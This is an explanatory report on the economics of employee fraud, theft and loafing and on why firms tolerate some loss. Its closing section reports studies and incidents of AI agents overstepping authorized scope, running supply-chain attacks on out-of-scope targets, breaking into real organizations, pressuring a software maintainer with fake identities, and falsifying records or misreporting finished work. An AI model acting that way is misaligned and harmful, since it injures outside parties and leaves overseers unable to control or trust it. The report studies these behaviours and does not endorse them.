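This nearly happened in a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey of almost 5,000 people about identity theft. The Commission discarded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have raised the estimated national loss from $15.6 billion to about $53 billion.

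Florêncio and Herley argue that errors like these don't cancel out, because a reported loss can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. If someone who lost $5,000 adds a zero by mistake, the survey total rises by $45,000. To offset that, nine other victims who each lost $5,000 would have to report no loss.

The problem is worse because few respondents have any loss to report. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate depends on 20 answers, and if their losses are as unequal as American wealth, about half of the estimated total would come from one person. If 1% of respondents are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reports are false.

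A high ratio of the average to the median is a simple sign that the average may mislead. The ratio is about 4 for American household wealth, and Florêncio and Herley consider anything with a higher ratio too concentrated to measure with a survey of practical size. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center had a ratio of almost 10. ACFE's cases have a ratio of 14 even after capping, although ACFE surveys investigators, who should know the amounts better than the typical phishing victim.

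The claim that the bias is always upward is too strong for employee fraud. Employers who haven't discovered a theft report no loss, and these omissions could easily outweigh the exaggerations. Even a survey with honest answers will usually underestimate the average loss, because most samples include too few of the rare, enormous losses. If the largest answers are true, deleting them would make the underestimate worse.

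Researchers who study wealth deal with this by surveying the rich separately. The US Survey of Consumer Finances sampled 3,824 ordinary households and another 438 from two much wealthier groups. Fraud researchers can't easily copy this, because nobody has a list of the firms with the largest hidden thefts.

### Repeat offenders

Misconduct can also be concentrated in a few people. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied the public disciplinary records of American financial advisers. Their data cover about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted six types of record as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulators' penalties and customer complaints that ended in a settlement.

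About 7% of advisers had such a record, and between a quarter and a third of those had more than one. In any one year, only 0.6% of advisers received a new one. Egan and colleagues used this to work out how many repeat offenders there would be if misconduct struck at random. Advisers with a record stayed in the data for an average of 3.6 years after their first offense, so the share with a second one would be

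1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 = 2%.

The actual share was more than ten times as high. Past offenders were also five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even when compared with advisers in the same firm, county and year. One offense can lead to several records, but this is unlikely to explain all the repetition, because nine years after an offense the chance of a new record was still 1.5% a year, more than twice the average.

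Employers only partly limit repeat misconduct. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records.

Even so, banning everyone with a record would not prevent most misconduct. If the 7% of advisers with records offend at five times the average rate, they commit about 35% of new offenses, and advisers with clean records commit the other 65%.

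In ACFE's cases, first offenders seem to matter even more. Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026) reports that 85% of the perpetrators had no known history of discipline for fraud and only 4% had a prior fraud conviction. Some perpetrators without a record may have stolen before, because employers referred only 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Employers may also have turned away many applicants with known records.

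Frequent offenders don't necessarily cause the largest losses. The average settlement for adviser misconduct was about $550,000, or about 14 times the median of $40,000, and the ratio in ACFE's cases was almost the same. A firm that dismisses everyone after a first offense may have far fewer incidents and still suffer a ruinous loss from someone it had no reason to suspect.

### Quiet years

A firm's own history is therefore a poor guide to its expected loss, the probability-weighted average of all its possible losses. If a large firm has one fraud a year, and its losses follow the lognormal curve fitted to ACFE's cases, its expected loss is $2.1 million a year. But there is a 60% chance that it will go ten years without a fraud above $5.9 million, the threshold for the top 5%. The average loss in such a decade is about $460,000 a year, so the firm's records would understate its expected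 loss by almost four-fifths.

The same thing can happen at a small firm. The wholesaler's driver takes $19,000 worth of fittings every year. Suppose there is also a 3% chance each year that her bookkeeper will steal $1 million by forging payments to suppliers. That adds $30,000 a year to her expected loss, for a total of $49,000. She has a 74% chance of getting through ten years without the larger theft, and in that case her records would show an average loss of only $19,000 a year.

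Combining many firms' records helps capture rare, large losses, but taking the median hides them. The range of 0.5% to 2% of revenue for insider fraud starts from the median known loss at US public companies. If 99 companies lose 1% of revenue and one company of the same size loses the equivalent of all its revenue, the median is 1% but the average is about 2%. The range therefore fits a typical company in a typical year better than companies as a whole. Surveys can miss the worst cases even when they report an average, because a company bankrupted by an employee can't answer later surveys.

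## What share of output is lost in all?

Most of these estimates describe a typical firm in a typical year, so a total built from them leaves out rare disasters. Even that limited total is hard to calculate. One example is a hypothetical plumbing supplies distributor with 400 employees, $100 million in revenue and $20 million in payroll. It is 20 times the size of the wholesaler's firm, with the same proportions.

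### A first attempt at the sum

Three of the estimates convert easily into dollars.

| Loss | Rate | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Known fraud of all kinds | 1.06% of revenue | $1.06 million |
| Employee theft of stock | 0.46% of revenue | $0.46 million |
| Time at work spent neither working nor eating | 3.16% of payroll | $0.63 million |
| Total | 2.15% of revenue | $2.15 million |

The fraud rate is the 2024 median from the ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration survey of US public companies. The other two rates come from NRF's last shrinkage survey and the American time diaries.

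The sum is about 2% of revenue, but it is a poor estimate of what employees' self-interest costs the distributor. Outsiders commit much of the known fraud. If insiders commit a quarter to a half of it, only $270,000 to $530,000 of the first line belongs in the total. That line also leaves out undetected fraud.

The first two lines overlap as well. If the distributor catches a storeman stealing boilers, the boilers may count both as known fraud and as missing stock. At the rate in the Hayes survey, where retailers caught thefts worth about 0.01% of sales, the double counting would be $10,000. But it could reach $460,000 if the company reports as known fraud all the missing stock it blames on staff. The sum also mixes a median with two averages, so it is neither the typical total nor the average one.

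Fraud examiners estimate that organizations lose 5% of revenue to fraud. Here that would be $5 million from fraud alone, more than twice the sum of all three lines. Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year* reports that the median fraud in wholesale trade cost $256,000 in ACFE's latest study, among the highest of any industry. Losing $5 million would take about 20 frauds of that size a year, or one for every 20 employees. Three or four frauds of the study's average size would also be enough, but few firms with 400 employees can suffer that many every year.

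The ranges that try to correct the figures in the table are a better starting point. Insider fraud, including theft of stock, at 0.5% to 2% of revenue would cost the distributor $0.5 million to $2 million. Loafing at 1.6% to 5% of paid time would cost another $0.3 million to $1 million, for a total of $0.8 million to $3 million.

### Stolen goods and unworked hours

Not all of that money is lost output. Suppose the wholesaler's driver sells the $19,000 worth of fittings he stole to a plumber for $12,000. The owner loses $19,000, the driver gains $12,000, and the plumber saves $7,000. The fittings still get used. Economists call this a transfer, because the theft changes who has the goods without reducing how many there are.

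Theft still uses up some resources. The driver spends time finding a buyer, and a few fittings may rust in his garage. The owner may buy locks and cameras, which take labor and materials that could have gone into something else. This spending on prevention can be a larger loss to the economy than the stolen goods.

When a packer spends an hour on her phone while orders wait, nobody gets that hour's work. Output falls by the full value of the unpacked orders, but people as a whole lose less than that because she enjoys the break. The two sales representatives with a side business are an intermediate case. Their 800 hours produced something, but not for the employer who paid for them.

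Lost output also has to be measured against value added rather than revenue. If the distributor pays its suppliers $70 million of its $100 million in revenue, its value added, or contribution to national output, is $30 million. The $0.63 million of time in the table is 0.63% of revenue but 2.1% of value added.

### When wages already allow for it

Employers who expect some pilfering can pay lower wages. Suppose a bar would pay $20 an hour to bartenders who never stole drinks, but expects its bartenders to steal about $1 worth an hour. If it pays them $19, its total cost is the same as with honest staff. The drinks are in effect part of their pay, and counting them as a loss would ignore what the bar saves on wages. An honest bartender there earns $1 an hour less than his work is worth, so he has a reason to leave.

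The same can happen with time. An employer who expects seven and a half hours of work from an eight-hour day may set the daily wage for seven and a half. The firm then gets the work it pays for, but produces less than it would if people worked all eight hours and were paid for them.

Jensen and Meckling made a similar argument about shares. Investors will pay less for a firm's shares if they expect its manager to spend the firm's money on himself, so an owner who sells some shares bears the expected cost.

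Employers can lower wages to offset only the losses they expect. A bar owner may know roughly how much beer disappears, but no firm sets its bookkeeper's salary on the assumption that she will steal $1 million. Minimum wages also limit how far pay can fall. Lower pay is therefore more likely to offset long breaks and small thefts than major fraud. None of the estimates in the table accounts for this offset, so they may overstate what employers lose from everyday misconduct.

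### Comparing owners with hired managers

Another approach is to compare whole firms to find the difference that self-interest makes. Ang and colleagues did this for small corporations, using those run by their sole owners as the baseline. They measured both operating expenses as a share of sales and sales per dollar of assets.

Suppose firms run by a sole owner spend 40 cents on operating expenses for every dollar of sales, and firms run by a hired manager spend 43. The method would put the agency cost at 3% of sales, or $3 million a year at the distributor.

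An honest manager could produce the same gap. If the wholesaler takes no salary from her $5 million firm and lives on the profits, her work adds nothing to its expenses. If she then retires and hires a manager for $150,000, expenses rise by 3% of sales even if he does the job exactly as she did.

Owners also choose how to run their firms, and a business that needs a lot of outside capital may differ from a corner shop in ways that affect its costs. *Ownership structure and corporate performance* (Demsetz and Villalonga, 2001) allowed for the possibility that a firm's circumstances shape its ownership, and found no statistically significant relation between ownership structure and performance. *Agency costs, ownership structure and corporate governance mechanisms* (Singh and Davidson, 2003) found that large listed companies used their assets better when managers owned more shares, but that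 this ownership did little to deter excessive discretionary spending.

The most ambitious estimate covers a whole economy. Gogineni, Linn and Yadav, in *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms*, used accounts from 107,535 British companies for the 2006 fiscal year. They point out that Ang and colleagues relied on a 1992 telephone survey of firms that chose to take part, a weak basis for claims about the economy.

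Their own baseline is firms with several equal owners who run the business themselves. They matched other firms to these by size and industry and treated the other firms' extra operating expenses as the cost of agency problems, which include conflicts between owners and managers and controlling shareholders taking advantage of smaller ones.

| Type of company | Share of all assets | Extra operating expenses | Share of UK GDP |
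|---|---|---|---|
| Public companies | 57.5% | £53.1 billion | 3.6% |
| Private, with both kinds of conflict | 29% | £27 billion | 1.8% |
| Private, with owner–manager conflict only | 10.5% | About £1 billion | About 0.1% |
| Private, with conflict between owners only | 1% | About £1 billion | About 0.1% |

The total is £82.1 billion, or 5.6% of GDP. A second calculation, based on lost earnings, gives about £47 billion, or 3.2%. If all the extra spending had been wasted, earnings should have fallen by about as much. Some of the spending may therefore have brought in income, or the two calculations may measure different things.

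Gogineni and colleagues call these back-of-the-envelope estimates. Firms with neither conflict held less than 2% of all assets, so the estimates come from comparing nearly the whole corporate economy with a small, unusual group. Large public companies probably have few close matches in that group, yet they account for almost two-thirds of the total.

Much of the 5.6% may also have little to do with employees. For example, a majority shareholder who makes the company rent his building at twice the market price exploits the other owners, and his gain offsets most of their loss. In private firms where the only conflict was between owners and managers, the cost was about £1 billion. If the cost were equally low relative to assets everywhere, the total would be less than 1% of GDP.

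These comparisons also miss most of the theft and loafing by ordinary employees. If storemen steal 1% of sales at both owner-run and manager-run firms, their theft adds nothing to the difference between the two. Comparing managers therefore can't be used to check an estimate made by adding up theft and loafing, because the two methods mostly measure different people's behavior.

### The cost of disengagement

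Gallup, the American polling firm, publishes a much larger figure every year. Its *State of the Global Workplace 2026* (2026) reports that only 20% of employees worldwide were engaged in 2025, and that low engagement cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or 9% of GDP. Its web page dates the loss to "last year", which would be 2025, but the press release (Gallup, 2026) dates it to 2024.

The calculation starts with a questionnaire about people's experience of their jobs. A proprietary formula sorts them into engaged, not engaged and actively disengaged. Gallup then takes the correlation between engagement and productivity from published studies and converts it into money with a standard method called utility analysis. In its simplest form, the loss per employee is

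correlation × gap in engagement × value of a one-unit difference in performance,

with engagement and performance both measured in standard deviations.

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.2, employees who aren't engaged score 1.5 standard deviations below those who are, and one standard deviation of performance is worth 30% of pay. The loss is then 0.2 × 1.5 × 30% = 9% of pay for each employee who isn't engaged. If 80% of the distributor's staff aren't engaged, it loses about $1.4 million a year. These inputs are invented, but halving the correlation would halve the loss.

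The method assumes that engagement caused all of the correlation. But people may also feel better about their work because their branch is doing well, or because a good manager improves both morale and sales.

Disengagement isn't the same as self-interest, either. Gallup describes employees who are not engaged as "putting time but not energy or passion into their work", which could describe a bookkeeper who does everything her contract requires and goes home at five. Gallup attributes the lack of engagement partly to employers who don't meet employees' needs. An employee who is enthusiastic about her job could still steal from the till.

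The $10 trillion is best read as an estimate of what the world might gain if everyone were engaged. Global engagement has never exceeded 23% in Gallup's data, so nobody has observed anything close to that. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Gallup's *State of the Global Workplace* (2025) said that disengagement cost $438 billion in 2024, less than a twentieth of the later figure, but this seems to cover only the effect of that year's two-point fall in engagement. Gallup also sells advice on raising engagement, so it has an interest in a large figure.

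### What every total leaves out

Nobody records most low effort, but the restaurants that installed theft-detection software offer one clue to what it costs. Existing servers' extra sales afterward came to roughly 1.6% of revenue. If the distributor's staff could sell 1.6% more by trying harder, the company would gain $1.6 million in sales but pay about $1.1 million of that to suppliers, leaving about $0.5 million.

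Managers' decisions in their own favor are also largely missing, because they often break no rule. Gogineni and colleagues found that executives at firms with agency problems earned significantly more than the firms' size and performance would predict, and that their pay depended less on results. They also cite a 2012 study by Edgerton, which found that public companies overused corporate jets compared with similar private ones. The Finnish study of chief executives gives a rough idea of how large this kind of loss is in small firms. Its larger estimate, a 2.8% gain in value added per worker under majority owners, would be worth about $0.8 million at the distributor.

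Harm to customers and the public can even show up as a gain for the employer. A financial adviser who sells a retired couple an unsuitable investment earns his firm a fee, and the firm loses money only if they complain and win. Sotheby's profited from price-fixing. The nurses' absence in Udaipur cost patients money but left the clinics' budgets unchanged. Including these losses in the total would require data on customers, patients and taxpayers that employers don't have.

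### A range

These pieces give a rough range for the distributor's total loss. The low estimate leaves out slow work and managers' decisions because the evidence on them is so thin.

| Loss | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Insider fraud and theft | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Time not worked | $0.3 million | $1.0 million |
| Slow or careless work | Not counted | $0.5 million |
| Managers' decisions in their own favor | Not counted | $0.8 million |
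| Total | $0.8 million | $4.3 million |

A company whose payroll is a fifth of its revenue probably loses about 1% to 4% of revenue to its employees' self-interest in an ordinary year. Excluding fraud and theft, which are transfers, it loses roughly $0.3 million to $2.3 million of output, or 1% to 8% of value added. Both ranges exclude the cost of monitoring and harm to outsiders.

The low end is fairly secure. Its weakest part is the guess about how much fraud insiders commit, but halving that guess would still leave the total above 0.5% of revenue. Lower wages could offset some of the employer's loss, but they wouldn't restore the lost output.

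The high end is much less certain. It requires every loss to be near the top of its range at once. Its figure for slow work comes from American restaurants, and its figure for managers comes from small Finnish firms. It may also count some idle minutes twice. But losses from low effort could be much larger in jobs where nobody can measure output, and a single large fraud could push a firm's loss far above 4% of revenue.

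## Why do organizations leave these losses in place?

The distributor's managers could reduce its losses by counting stock more often, hiring more supervisors or searching every van. Most firms do some of this but stop long before their losses reach zero. Economists' usual explanation is that further measures would cost more than they saved.

### Monitoring until it stops paying

Becker (1974) asked "how many offenses should be permitted" in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He proposed choosing the level of enforcement that minimizes the sum of the net harm from offenses, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. He applied the same reasoning to private spending on guards, alarms and accountants. A firm following this rule would add monitoring until the last dollar spent prevents just one dollar of loss.

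Suppose staff at one of the distributor's warehouses would steal $500,000 worth of stock a year if nobody checked on them. Each unit of monitoring, such as an extra monthly stock count, costs $10,000 a year and cuts whatever theft remains by about 9.5%. With m units, the yearly loss is

loss = $500,000 × e^(−0.1m).

| Units of monitoring | Cost of monitoring | Remaining theft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
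| 0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $184,000 | $284,000 |
| 16 | $160,000 | $101,000 | $261,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | $68,000 | $268,000 |
| 30 | $300,000 | $25,000 | $325,000 |
| 50 | $500,000 | $3,000 | $503,000 |

The 16th unit prevents about $10,600 of theft, slightly more than it costs, but a 17th would prevent only $9,600. The firm therefore buys 16 units and still loses about $100,000 to theft. Buying 50 units would prevent almost all theft but leave the firm worse off than if it had never checked.

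If cheaper cameras halve the price of monitoring to $5,000 a unit, the firm buys 23 units and the remaining loss halves to about $50,000, even though the managers' tolerance of theft and the staff's honesty haven't changed.

The remaining loss is also a poor measure of how honest the staff are. If they would steal $1 million unchecked, the firm would buy 23 units at the original price and again lose about $100,000. The losses match exactly only because of the formula in this example, but firms with less honest staff generally have more reason to monitor them. Two firms can therefore report similar losses even if one spends far more on security.

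### When other people bear part of the loss

The firm counts only its own losses when it decides how much monitoring to buy. Suppose the stolen goods are boilers that end up with unlicensed fitters, whose customers pay a dollar in repairs for every dollar's worth of stock the distributor loses. The combined cost of monitoring and both losses is lowest at 23 units of monitoring, priced at $10,000 each, which leaves the distributor and the customers with losses of $50,000 each. But the seven extra units would cost the distributor $70,000 and save it only about $51,000, so it has no reason to buy them.

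Firms can also monitor more than is good for everyone else. Becker points out that offenders can switch victims, so some of the theft that one firm's guards prevent may move to its neighbors. He also subtracts the offender's gain from the harm, which a firm protecting its own stock has no reason to do.

### Paying people more, or holding their money

Employers can also discourage misconduct by making a job more costly to lose. According to Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, employees who care only about their own gain will work properly if

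chance of getting caught × cost of losing the job ≥ gain from shirking.

Suppose loafing for a year is worth $2,000 to a storeman, and his supervisor has a 20% chance of catching him. To deter him, losing the job must cost him at least $10,000. If the chance of being caught rises to 40%, $5,000 is enough. An employer can therefore supervise less closely if it pays an efficiency wage, which is more than the employee could earn elsewhere, because he then loses more if he is fired.

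If all employers raise pay, they hire fewer people, so a dismissed storeman would probably spend some time unemployed before finding another job that pays as well. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the threat of unemployment stops employees from shirking. Unemployed people would gladly work for less, but employers don't hire them because they couldn't trust them to work hard at a lower wage.

Nobody shirks in this model, so a survey of theft and loafing would find no loss. The cost of employees' self-interest would instead appear as higher wages and unemployment.

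Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) considers how to pay officials who might take bribes. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017) gives police and auditors as examples and explains that, in the model, an official who gets caught has to take the wage he could earn elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a buyer at the distributor who could take a $1,000 kickback with a 10% chance of getting caught. Nine times in ten he would gain $1,000, and one time in ten he would lose whatever he earns above his outside wage, so that extra pay must be at least $9,000 to keep him honest.

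That is expensive, but the distributor could recover the money by charging him $9,000 to take the job. The fee works like a bond, since he earns it back only if he stays honest. Paying low wages at first and high wages later has a similar effect, because an employee who loses his job early never gets the higher pay.

A basic problem with both arrangements, Shapiro and Stiglitz argue, is that the employer can cheat too. It could falsely accuse the buyer and keep his bond, or dismiss him just before his higher pay begins. A good reputation helps, but job applicants often can't tell whether a firm's past dismissals were fair.

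### Why firms monitor so much

Becker's reasoning also leads to the strange conclusion that the cheapest policy is to catch very few thieves and punish them very severely. A 10% chance of a $1,000 penalty and a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 penalty both cost a thief $100 on average, so they deter theft equally if thieves care only about the average penalty. But catching one thief in 1,000 takes far fewer inspectors than catching one in ten.

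Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) applied this to employers in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*. If ordinary management would expose one theft in 100 anyway, and a theft is worth $500, a bond of $50,000 is enough to deter it. The firm could then spend nothing on monitoring, pay no extra wages and still have no theft.

Real employers do a lot of monitoring rather than relying mainly on rare checks and harsh punishment, and employees still steal from them. Dickens and colleagues found that about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, although supervisors organize work as well as monitor it. Guarding against theft and other losses cost the typical large retailer about 0.42% of its sales, according to a 1985 survey of 168 such companies. Firms also look at every expense claim, at least briefly, when they could check a few and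 punish false ones harshly.

Dickens and colleagues considered several reasons why firms don't rely on large bonds:

- Employees may not have $50,000. But most have some money, and firms rarely ask for even a small bond.
- Employees may fear losing a bond through a false accusation. More accurate monitoring should then be welcome, yet workers objected strongly to monitoring by computer.
- The employer may keep the bond dishonestly. Giving forfeited bonds to charity wouldn't solve this, because the employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to demand extra work. But if this fear were the main obstacle, large firms with good reputations could ask for bigger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, and in fact they pay more.
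- Courts refuse to enforce penalties in a contract that exceed the harm done, although they generally allow dismissal.
- Harsh penalties seem unfair. Managers are reluctant to impose them, and honest employees may resent working under them.

Dickens and colleagues find the last two explanations the most plausible and suspect that fairness matters most. They have little direct evidence for this, but it fits the laboratory game in which people gave less when someone imposed a minimum on them.

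If dismissal is the harshest penalty an employer can realistically impose, it has to catch a fair number of offenders to deter the rest, and that costs money. Employees also differ in how tempted they are, and employers can't easily tell which ones are more tempted. Deterring the most determined thief would require checks or higher wages that are wasted on everyone else, so many firms settle for deterring most employees and accept some losses from the others.

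### Fraud as a cost of doing business

People who work in payments make a similar argument about customers. Patrick McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022) is about purchases outsiders make with stolen card numbers, which he says cost businesses $10 billion to $20 billion a year. An online shop could prevent nearly all of this fraud by phoning every new customer, but many honest customers would buy elsewhere.

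McKenzie expects businesses with high profit margins to tolerate more fraud. Suppose a software company and a games console shop each sell a $100 product, which costs the software company $10 to supply and the shop $90. A fraudulent order costs the software company $10, while driving away an honest customer costs it $90 in profit, so it should accept up to nine fraudulent orders to keep one honest customer. For the shop, one fraudulent order cancels the profit from nine honest ones.

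McKenzie traces the title of *Fraud levels are a policy choice* to the book *Lying for Money*, in which Dan Davies calls fraud "an equilibrium quantity". Davies argues that we can neither check everything nor check nothing, so the amount of checking we choose determines the amount of fraud.

Controls on employees can also get in the way of honest business. The wholesaler already loses some orders while her sales manager waits for her to approve large discounts. If she had to approve every discount, she might prevent a few more bad deals but lose many more good ones.

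McKenzie describes fraud as a necessary expense, like rent or advertising. The retail executives Beck interviewed went further and relabeled some losses as costs. One, he reports in Security Management, counted a loss only if it went over budget. If that executive budgeted $1 million for damaged goods and $950,000 worth were damaged, there would be no loss to report. Another said a loss converted into a cost was "not on my agenda anymore".

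Beck rejects this relabeling. He defines a loss as something that contributes nothing identifiable to income, however predictable it is. A security guard's wages are a cost because the firm expects something in return, but stolen stock is a loss even if the firm planned for it. This seems right, and it shows why comparing fraud to rent is misleading. The easy checkout brings in customers, but the fraud doesn't, so the shop would be better off without the fraud if everything else stayed the same.

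### Whether firms have done the sum

The claim that firms have chosen the best level of loss is hard to disprove, since any loss can look worth tolerating if one assumes that preventing it is expensive enough. Some firms do seem to have weighed a loss against the cost of preventing it. Dickens and colleagues describe how employees in the 1980s kept the frequent-flyer miles from business trips and sometimes chose worse flights to earn them. Experts estimated that companies could save up to $3 billion a year by claiming these rewards. One large oil company had three clerks who did nothing but collect the miles, but most major companies had apparently given up because collecting them cost more than it was worth.

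This decision is unusually easy for frequent-flyer miles, because the company knows who has them and roughly what they are worth. A firm that is missing stock usually doesn't know how much of it employees took, let alone how much another guard would save.

Underestimating theft can be expensive. Suppose the warehouse manager believes her staff would steal $200,000 a year unchecked, but the true figure is $500,000. She buys seven units of monitoring at $10,000 each and expects theft to fall to about $100,000, but it falls only to about $248,000. Theft and monitoring together cost the firm about $57,000 a year more than they would with 16 units, yet she sincerely believes that more monitoring wouldn't be worth the money.

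If managers already know how much they are losing and have chosen the best response, telling them the amount should change nothing. The restaurants studied by Pierce and colleagues come close to a test of this, and theft there fell once managers saw the reports. But the software also made theft easier to detect, which would have given even well-informed managers reason to tolerate less of it.

The people who decide on monitoring may also have their own interests. Beck describes retailers where spoiled or damaged goods are recorded as "shrinkage" once the company starts judging performance by the amount of waste. This makes a manager look better but saves the firm nothing. The health officials in Udaipur had even less reason to weigh costs against benefits, because they lost nothing by excusing an absent nurse.

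McKenzie doesn't assume that the current amount of fraud is the best amount. In his introduction to *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets, with Jetson Leder-Luis*, a Complex Systems podcast episode on healthcare fraud against the US government, he repeats that the best amount is above zero but suggests that fairly routine work could perhaps prevent tens of billions of dollars of this fraud.

Deliberate tolerance is therefore a good explanation for small, visible losses such as long breaks and frequent-flyer miles. It is a weaker explanation for hidden fraud, because a firm can at most have decided how hard to look for it. Some of those losses probably persist because nobody has measured them or because the person who could stop them has no reason to.

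### Tolerated losses and acceptable harm

Even a firm that has correctly weighed the cost of theft against the cost of monitoring hasn't decided that theft is acceptable. If the warehouse manager sees a storeman loading a stolen boiler into his car, she will stop him and probably dismiss him, even though her budget allows for $100,000 of theft. She tolerates only the thefts that would cost too much to find, and she will tolerate fewer if monitoring gets cheaper.

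Her decision also can't settle what other people should put up with. McKenzie makes an exception for identity theft, where companies can take risks that fall on other people. A lender that approves loans after a few quick questions gains customers, but if it lends to an impostor, the person he impersonated may spend months clearing their name. The lender could therefore be satisfied with a level of fraud that is far too high for the victims.

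Making the lender compensate these victims in full would give it a reason to count their losses. Likewise, the distributor would choose 23 units of monitoring if it had to pay for the boiler repairs. But Becker accepts that fines can't be the only remedy when the harm is more than the offender can pay, and he sees obvious merit in the argument that no amount of money could make up for a murder.

How much misconduct an employer can reasonably tolerate depends on what it could lead to as well as what it usually costs. An operator who sleeps for two hours of a night shift costs his employer two hours' pay, whether he works in a warehouse or a nuclear power plant. In the 1980s, control room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania commonly slept on shift. Dickens and colleagues report that the plant faced a fine of more than $1 million and an expected closure of over 20 months,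 during which its owners were spending about $14 million a month on replacement power. People living nearby would have borne much of the harm from an accident, but had no say in how closely the owners watched the operators.

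## How often do AI agents misbehave at work?

Employers now give some of their work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, such as fixing code or searching files. Some agents have ignored instructions, claimed to have finished work they hadn't, or broken into other organizations' computers. Published rates vary widely. In ordinary chats, one OpenAI model misrepresented finished work in about 0.3% of its replies. In a test of whether agents would overstep their authority, another did so 48% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured human employees in a way that allows comparison with either figure.

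### From staged conflicts to real targets

Early evidence came from scenarios that researchers wrote to provoke misconduct. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would threaten or harm company representatives who were defending legitimate interests. The 2026 paper tested the opposite conflict, in which serving the company meant breaking the law, and found agents that covered up fraud and violent crime. These agents resemble the salesman who lies about the lead in a tap to win an order for his firm.

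Since then, agents have acted against real people without anyone writing such a scenario. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts, or runs, by agents based on seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

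In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs, but that is weak evidence that they never would. If they misbehaved in one run out of 15, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs.

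The 21% is also less reliable than it looks because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity, so they are closer to one large incident than to 19 separate ones.

The setup also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the intended limits, but other agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI's account of the runs, the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what agents could do on the open internet. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

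### Four rates for one model

AISI ran a later test entirely inside a simulation, again without the filters. It counted how often agents completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, on targets outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

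Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated instruction to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the instruction was probably automated. A buyer who asks to exceed his budget and gets the same answer might also go ahead, so some of these cases are less clearly misconduct than an employee secretly breaking a rule. But the buyer would have much less excuse for attacking another company.

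OpenAI built its own test after its agents attacked another company in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. The ranking is reversed on this test.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July runs with open internet | Unsanctioned action against real people or organizations | 3% | No figure |
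| AISI, simulation | Completed supply-chain attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI, other hacking tests | Attempt to cheat | 12.6% | No figure |
| OpenAI, test of scope | Going beyond the authorized target | 48% | 0% |

The third row comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Every model it tested attempted this at least some of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8% of runs.

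Sol's rate is 16 times as high in the last row as in the first, so none of these figures can be taken as its general rate of misbehavior. Astra's 0% shouldn't be taken as a general rate either. If OpenAI trained Astra on situations like those in its test, a perfect score there would be weak evidence about how it behaves in different situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

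Broader definitions produce even higher rates. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested agents on office-style computer tasks and found unsafe behavior in 4,461 of 6,560 runs, or about two-thirds. In 810 of the unsafe runs, the agent completed the task and an employer who checked only the finished work would have seen no sign of the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for people who run such systems, cautions that the benchmark's result "is not a production incident rate".

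### Incidents without a base

AI agents breached real systems at several companies and public bodies in 2026. In July, Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, disclosed an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during its tests, after a misconfiguration left a testing environment connected to the internet. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists all of these as incidents during testing.

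Some details make the incidents look worse than software faults. According to *AI Safety* (2026), an overview of the incidents, OpenAI's agents falsified the record of what they had done, and an older Claude model continued after recognizing that its target was probably real.

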